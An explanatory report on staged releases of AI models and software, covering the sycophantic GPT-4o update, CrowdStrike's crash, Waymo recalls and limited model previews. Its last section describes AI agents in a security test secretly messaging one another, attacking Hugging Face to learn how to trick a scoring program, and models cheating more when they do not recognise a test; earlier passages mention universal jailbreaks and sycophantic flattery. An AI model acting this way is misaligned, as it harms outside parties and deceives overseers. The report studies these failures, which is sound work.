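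Even a perfect simulation could miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would reliably recognise a new kind of failure once it had appeared ten times. With 700,000 conversations, the audit would therefore reliably catch only kinds of failure that occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. A failure just below that rate would still occur nearly 30,000 times in every billion answers. For behaviours that the graders already know how to spot, OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million answers would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so OpenAI still relies on experts to search for such failures.

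### Which conditions of a local trial can statistics meet?

Statistics helps more with measurement than with any of the other five conditions. Once someone has decided what to count, a developer can work out in advance how many users a stage needs and how large a harm could still exist if the stage detects none. Statistical methods can also provide a stopping rule with known error rates that remains valid when people check the results every day, though the company's managers decide whether to follow it.

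Random selection makes the trial more like full use because the early users are a fair sample of all users, unlike volunteers or the highest-paying subscribers. But a world in which 1% of people have a model still differs from one in which everybody does, and the sample does not represent people who will find new uses for the model later. Random selection also does not make slow harms appear sooner, so a developer can calculate how many users to watch but has to guess how long to watch them.

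Containment and reversibility have to come from how the developer builds and releases the system. Statistical tests cannot provide them, and they give wrong answers when containment fails. Suppose 1% of users receive a model that writes more convincing fraudulent emails. The victims are spread across the population, so people on the old version lose as much money as people on the new one. The A/B test shows no difference in losses, and the developer widens the release.

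## What have gradual releases caught and missed in practice?

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but the company began withdrawing it four days after the wider release started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a faulty model passed a small trial. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

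### How the flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, aimed mainly at its personality and helpfulness. To make an update, the company trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. Teams test many small adjustments separately before combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of fresh data, user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

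Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Tests of the separate parts could not reveal this, so the checks on the combined model had to:

| Check | What it examined | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
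| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Whether the model behaves as it should in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between paired answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for flattery either, and some worried more about the change in the model's tone and style.

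OpenAI then trusted the results of its automated tests and A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later described the launch as a mistake. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest error was to override people who had spent time with the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched the early signals for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

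Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected what users reported in the meantime. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, and told another user after an hour's conversation that they were a divine messenger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The brief also lists more serious cases from a New York Times investigation, including the death of a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who charged at police officers with a knife. It does not tie those cases to the April update, and it notes that flattery was a problem both before and after the update. It is therefore unclear how much harm this version caused.

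### Why the trial could not see the fault

The A/B test measured what users liked, and people like being flattered. OpenAI made this worse by partly training the new version to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counting those ratings to decide whether it was better. Ratings would have risen whether the answers had become more useful or just more flattering, and a larger trial would only have measured the same misleading quantity more precisely. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery could not improve, such as how often the model agrees with a false statement when the user seems to believe it. Georgetown Law points out that public test sets for sycophancy exist.

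Ratings also record a first reaction, and some people change their minds later. Goldman (2025) writes in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that ChatGPT's praise for her article outlines felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the episode that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

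Users helped expose the fault by posting many examples on social media. A thumbs-up is one person's opinion of one answer, and someone whose business plan gets extravagant praise can't easily tell that everyone else's plan is getting it too. The pattern probably became obvious only when people saw one another's answers. This suggests that a longer intermediate stage would have helped, even with the same poor measurements. If OpenAI had stopped at a tenth of its users for a week, tens of millions of people could still have posted the same complaints while everyone else kept the old version. Instead it went from a small test to everyone in about a day, and took roughly two more days to recognise the problem.

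### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It would also treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence rested on judgement and the A/B test looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated tests and experiments, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In some cases it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before release and give direct feedback.

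Georgetown Law looked into these promises in July 2025 and could not determine whether OpenAI had kept them. The company had published summaries of its fixes without technical details, had not arranged for outsiders to verify the fixes, and had not disclosed the standards a model must meet before release.

Later evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from OpenAI itself. The measurement promise has the best support. By 2026, OpenAI was running simulated deployments to look for answers that encourage emotional reliance, the sort of check it lacked in April 2025, though the simulations underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would give such answers. OpenAI also published known limitations as promised, including the GPT-6 models' weaker results on tests involving teenagers, but it released the models anyway, so a worse result on a test of behaviour does not always block a launch. The promise of an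 alpha phase applied only "in some cases", so an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken it.

A test for flattery may also miss subtle flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training a model against flattery might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice. Users would then have little to post about, and could no longer expose the problem the way they exposed the April update.

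### A security update sent to every machine

In 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released some of its software in stages, but not the kind that failed. Its main product, Falcon, includes a sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new version of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for, which skipped these stages because they had to keep up with new attacks.

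The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests missed this because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. Four files using the new type reached customers in March and April and worked well. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in field 21, and Windows crashed when sensors tried to read the missing value.

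The company believed the fifth release was safe partly because those four had succeeded. But none of them had used the field, so their success was no evidence about this fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, many of which kept restarting and crashing again, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows sensors back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

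CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the lack of a staged release as one of six findings. The company now releases pattern files in stages too, and customers can decide when and where to install them. Its other fixes include tests that put a specific pattern in every field and a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its data.

A staged release would have worked well for this fault, because the harm was quick and unmistakable. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in every thousand of the machines that crashed, it would have seen about 8,500 computers fail, most of them probably within minutes, and could have spared the rest. Unlike the problem with GPT-4o, this fault could have been detected without a clever measurement.

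### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, expands from place to place and from easier roads to harder ones. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, Fox News reported. A year later, it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and used freeways in five of them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

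Waymo has a good safety record on ordinary streets. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes (about 841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
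|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate does, perhaps because its cars use the same software everywhere. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is far too wide to be due to chance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. It also adjusts the human figures upward because an estimated third or so of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo publishes the data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals.

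The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million earlier miles, from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The two results for Austin do not contradict each other, because this study covered an older period and a broader class of crash. Together they suggest that an average over all cities can hide one where the service is doing badly.

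The 82% figure has other limits that matter for a staged release. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Waymo has also driven too few miles overall to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths, which is an example of the rare-harm problem from the previous section. The figure pools all software versions, so one bad release would hardly change the average.

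### Local roads, shared software

A fault in one such release appeared in September 2025. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. A long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Because of the combination, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could register as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's stop sign was still out. As with GPT-4o, a change that had seemed safe caused a fault in combination with something else.

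Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first known case of the fault came on 22 September, so the earlier, narrower phase had not revealed it. Cars meet stopped school buses only occasionally, and a few weeks of driving by part of the fleet may have been too little to expose the problem. After the broad deployment, all 3,067 driverless cars had the fault, whichever city they worked in. Waymo's limits on where its cars could drive did not contain the fault, because it came with the software.

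The company noticed a rise in such cases in October, wrote a fix, and installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the fix was in place. The fix did not end the problem, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was about six times as long as the period before.

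Sharing software also has an advantage, because a company can respond to one car's failure by changing its whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began changing its operations the same day. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and as an interim remedy Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). Taleb and colleagues praised this kind of learning from local failure, although in their account neighbours learn by watching, whereas Waymo changed every car itself.

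### The freeway suspension

Freeway construction zones have been harder for Waymo to learn from. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added precautions. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

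Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to company recall documents cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case that Potter describes, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

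On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department has no authority outside California, but Waymo used the same software on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it suspended rides there as well. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It fixed the second fault with an update before filing the recall. By the end of November it had no lasting remedy for the closed-lane fault other than keeping its cars off freeways.

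Rides on ordinary streets continued, and specialists behind the wheel kept testing on freeways. Before driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must convince the department that they reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This resembles the European rule for modified crops, under which a public authority decides whether the next step may go ahead. But California used its power after the expansion had failed, about five months after Waymo had judged its own repair good enough.

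Because freeway driving was a separate step, the company could withdraw from freeways without closing the rest of the service, and it did so twice before any of these incidents had injured anyone. The suspension therefore doesn't prove that city-by-city expansion failed. But expanding in steps did not let the company confirm that a repair worked. Construction zones differ, and a car that has learned to notice a closed ramp in Phoenix may still drive between cones near San Francisco.

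### Which conditions of a local trial each release met

| Condition | GPT-4o update | CrowdStrike file | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays inside the trial | Roughly, during the A/B test | No trial | Each failure stays on one stretch of road, but a faulty version reaches every city |
| Harm appears during the trial | Flattery did; its effects on people's lives could come later | It would have, within minutes | Not for school buses, where the first known case followed broad deployment |
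| Harm is measured | No | No planned stage at which to measure it | Yes, through monitoring and compulsory crash reports |
| Harm can be undone | The model, in about a day; what users did on its advice, no | The file, in 78 minutes; most machines, within ten days | The software, in about two weeks; any injury, no |
| Trial resembles full use | Largely, since real users took part | No, because no test used the 21st field properly | On familiar streets; much less on freeways |
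| Result can stop the expansion | It could have, but OpenAI overrode its testers | Nothing to stop | Yes, by decision of Waymo and of California |

In all three cases, the company aimed its precautions at something other than the fault that occurred. CrowdStrike released its program in stages but not its pattern files. Waymo controlled its expansion to new roads more tightly than its rollout of new software versions. OpenAI tested its model on a few people first, but only for qualities that flattery would improve. To know whether a release is gradual, a developer would therefore have to ask which step would expose each kind of fault and how many people would already have received the fault by then.

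Quickly withdrawing a product also did more to stop the harm than to repair it. OpenAI restored the old model in a day, but that did not help a person who had stopped taking medication over the weekend with ChatGPT's approval. Georgetown Law asked whether OpenAI had told affected users that the answers they received in those days could be unsafe. Such a warning might have undone some of the damage, and OpenAI knew how to reach its users, unlike a seed company whose rice has escaped.

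## Does giving a model to selected partners first make the trial local?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to withhold some of their most capable models from the public while a small number of chosen organisations used them. In the early stages described so far, developers mostly give a model to a random share of ordinary users, but in a limited preview the developer picks who takes part, sometimes with the government's help.

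### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. As Willison (2026) reported the same day, Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare, so it offered the model only to partners in a new scheme, Project Glasswing.

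Anthropic's named launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike, whose faulty file crashed millions of Windows machines in 2024. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

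A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 has new safeguards that block requests for help with hacking infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they sometimes block harmless requests, and reported that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

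Unlike a preview, this division between users can last. It resembles the permanent separation that would protect the regions in the earlier example, because the most dangerous abilities need never reach everyone. But both groups use the same model under different safeguards, so a fault in its ordinary behaviour, such as flattery, would reach both at once. A member of the public who got past Fable's safeguards would also have much of what the partners have.

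### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a week before Fable 5 came out. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

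The order has the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the partners who get the model next. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these "other trusted partners", so a model could go through a government stage and a partner stage before the public gets it. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead described up to a month of vetting before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage.

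All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless treats it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating the most advanced models before release. The evaluation covers only cyber abilities, so an update like the flattering GPT-4o would not have qualified for review, however many people it reached.

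Officials had 60 days, until the start of August, to set up the tests and the framework. OpenAI had a new model ready well before the deadline.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Techopedia adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

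The preview began the next day and covered three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies took part, all approved by the government. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with officials. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisation they were.

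In the same post, OpenAI objected to the procedure it was following. It did not believe that this kind of government access process "should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It presented the preview as the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Sol had not crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and pieces of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. But OpenAI also gave its own reason for caution, acknowledging that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

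While the partners used the models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had approved a wide launch. A White House official disputed this on the grounds that companies need no such permission. On 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, OpenAI released the models worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) said they would be fully available within 24 hours.

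### What changed in between

Nextgov asked OpenAI whether it had altered the models during the preview and got no reply before publishing *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The best evidence on this question comes from the two system cards, which are reports on safety testing. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) when the preview started and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the day of general release.

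| | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast answers from Sol that break the harassment policy | 8.6 per 100,000 | 8.6 per 100,000 |
| Risky cybersecurity test cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Risky biology test cases that it caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | Mentioned briefly | Results from four private firms and a British government institute |

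The figures barely changed, and most of the new material concerns attacks on the safeguards. Four private firms spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat the safeguards across many subjects. They began on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI reports that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

The UK AI Security Institute, which also tested the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The danger is probably lower than this speed suggests, because the testers, unlike a criminal, could see the safeguards' reasoning and get instant feedback.

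OpenAI also emphasized the stricter safeguards more in the second card. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and users could retry harmless requests on a less capable model. Because the comparison is with previous models, it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview.

The delay therefore seems to have helped OpenAI test and repair its safeguards. The 20 companies may not have been necessary for this, because the hired testers and the British institute could have done the same work without a preview. The forecasts of ordinary use did not depend on the partners, because OpenAI made them by simulating Sol's answers to old ChatGPT conversations. It printed the same numbers in both cards. OpenAI had also found before the preview that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to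 take actions users had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. OpenAI reported the same finding on the day of general release.

### What chosen partners can reveal

Previews like these serve mainly to give defenders time to repair weaknesses and to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. Picking the participants makes sense for those purposes, because a random 1% of ChatGPT's users would include some criminals and hardly anyone who maintains an operating system. Picking them also lets the developer cut off access quickly, since it knows every customer.

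Selected partners are badly suited to testing how a model behaves among ordinary people, because they use it at work, mostly for technical tasks. Hardly any of them are teenagers, or people who ask a chatbot whether to stop taking their medication. The developer also chose them because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so a preview without misuse reveals little about what the public will do. Hired testers fill part of that gap by imitating attackers, but no one in a preview imitates a lonely user who talks to the model every night for a year.

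Partners can test whether safeguards interfere with legitimate work, which OpenAI listed among the preview's aims. Businesses can also judge how well the product performs. In its July announcement, OpenAI quoted a report from Lovable, which sells software that builds apps. Lovable found that GPT-5.6 finished its work in about 25% fewer steps and got stuck 15% less often. The report is useful, but it comes from a customer with an interest in the product and doesn't address potential harms.

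Even for the people it includes, a preview provides less evidence than the number of users suggests. Suppose that 20 companies each give the model to 1,000 employees. Colleagues use it for similar work, often with the same instructions, so a second employee adds less information than a stranger would. Statisticians adjust for this with a number ρ (rho), which is 0 if colleagues' results are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if they are identical. With *m* users in each company, *n* users are worth about as much as

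*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is only 0.05, the 20,000 employees are worth about 390 independent users. By the rule of three, a preview in which none of them came to some particular harm would still allow a rate of nearly 0.8%. That would mean about 380,000 cases if 50 million people then used the model for the same length of time. With a random sample of 20,000, the limit would be 7,500.

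### Repairs travel further than the model

The effects of Project Glasswing were bound to spread beyond the partners, as Anthropic intended. When Microsoft, one of the partners, repairs a flaw in Windows, the repair goes to everyone who uses Windows. Attackers can then compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, so anyone who puts off installing the repair may be in more danger than before Microsoft found it.

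Organisations therefore have reason to hurry, and a hurried repair can break something else. Partners in a single scheme found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Nobody knows how often repairs cause major outages, but if one in 1,000 did, 10,000 repairs would cause about ten.

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a program that many banks use. The program's maker issues a fix, one bank installs it the same night without its usual tests, and the bank's payment system fails the next morning. Neither that bank nor the customers who cannot pay ever had access to the model.

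Even then, it would be hard to attribute the bank's losses to the preview. Someone else might have found the same flaw a month later, with another model or with none, and the bank would have needed the same hurried repair. Without the repair, it might have lost more to an attacker.

In this example, the preview limits who can use the model but not how far its effects spread. In the formula for regional trials, *c* was the chance that damage leaks out before anyone can stop it. When a model finds flaws in shared software, some effects almost always spread beyond the partners, although most are beneficial. Ending the preview would stop the partners from finding more flaws with that model, but it would not undo a bad repair or make people forget the flaws they already knew about.

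Software companies could also release repairs in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its pattern files. This limits the damage from a bad repair but leaves the machines repaired last exposed to a flaw that attackers may already understand. To help with this problem, the June order required the Treasury and security agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry within 30 days. The clearinghouse is to prevent duplicate searches for flaws, check reported flaws, and decide which repairs should come first.

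Previews are also only part of why the repair load is growing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes a specialist, Boehm, who says the number of reported flaws was rising before AI had much to do with it. Boehm expects it to keep rising whichever models come out, because people are producing so much more software, much of it with AI.

### The dispute over previews

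The best argument for previews is that Glasswing partners found many flaws before the public had a comparable Claude model. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long to people who would not use them safely, so the head start was temporary and worth using. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at attacking real targets, and said this advantage for defenders may shrink as models improve. But it concluded that defenders everywhere, not only selected partners, should get the model soon.

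Critics can reasonably call the choice of partners unfair. Anthropic gave some of the richest companies in the world early use of a valuable product and paid part of their costs. A small hospital had to wait, although it might have worse software and fewer security staff. The order mentions this problem and asks for help getting such tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In Anthropic's defence, small organisations run the big partners' software and benefit when those partners repair it. OpenAI's preview is harder to defend on this point, because outsiders do not know who was selected and so cannot judge the choice.

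A second complaint is about government power. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that researchers could get the same behaviour from several other models, including one of OpenAI's and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a filter and the Commerce Department confirmed that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts.

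Forkast finds it inconsistent that the government let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely a week later, even though the British institute had found potentially more severe jailbreaks. But both companies had worked to block the known techniques, OpenAI before its general release and Anthropic before Fable 5 returned. The difference was that Anthropic lost a product it was already selling, while OpenAI only had to delay a release.

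The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light said the executive order bars compulsory licensing. The order's text only prevents officials from using one section of it as authority for a licence, and leaves their other legal powers unchanged. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, but it received the government's request in the same month that Anthropic had to withdraw two models, and a company in that position might not feel free to refuse.

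The complaint that matters most for local testing is that a government review and a partner preview may lead people to believe a model is safe in ways that nobody examined. The GPT-5.6 review grew out of security concerns, and the partners were about 20 companies. OpenAI then expanded access from those companies to the whole world in a day. Releasing the model to a small random share of ordinary users for several weeks in between could have revealed faults that neither the officials nor the partners were in a position to see, while keeping those faults away from most people.

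## Which harms can a staged release not contain?

On 8 July 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 worldwide, AI agents in one of the company's internal security tests began leaving messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant each to work alone. By 13 July, about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. A staged release could not have limited this harm, because it came out of a test and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

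### Harm that leaves the test

OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

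The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. An agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave notes that other agents could read, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July.

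OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they concluded from a paper describing the test that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents obtained their codes, so the break-in gained them nothing.

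Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, reported it to the police, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed a problem on 19 July, after agents had turned to its internal systems. Staff connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July. By then the agents had obtained some private data from Hugging Face, whose chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

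Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of these messages in late May and also found that the agents had internet access they should not have had. The people who handled an outage the agents caused in early July had not heard about this. They repaired the damaged service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

The escaped rice strain LLRICE601 was also never put on sale. In both cases, a cautious release plan would have protected no one, because the leak came before any release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship that OpenAI was releasing that week, also took part in the attack, though Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. By then the government's tests and the partner preview were over, and OpenAI's alarm came ten days later.

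OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of this. It had switched many of them off to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT cut the rate of such break-ins more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These figures are plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI produced them after the incident, with monitors it had improved by studying what happened, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the safeguards.

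The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble when it gave agents internet access during a security test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Such a trial is hard to keep local because testers cannot see what agents would do with internet access without giving it to them, and that access lets the agents do damage outside the test.

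OpenAI and the institute both tightened their testing. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The six conditions therefore apply from the laboratory stage onwards, and it is too late for a developer to start meeting them at the first public stage.

### Tests that the model recognises

Developers who test a model in the laboratory hope that it will behave the same way in use. But recent models often write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and some then behave differently. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

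In November 2026 a researcher who writes as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, testers whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

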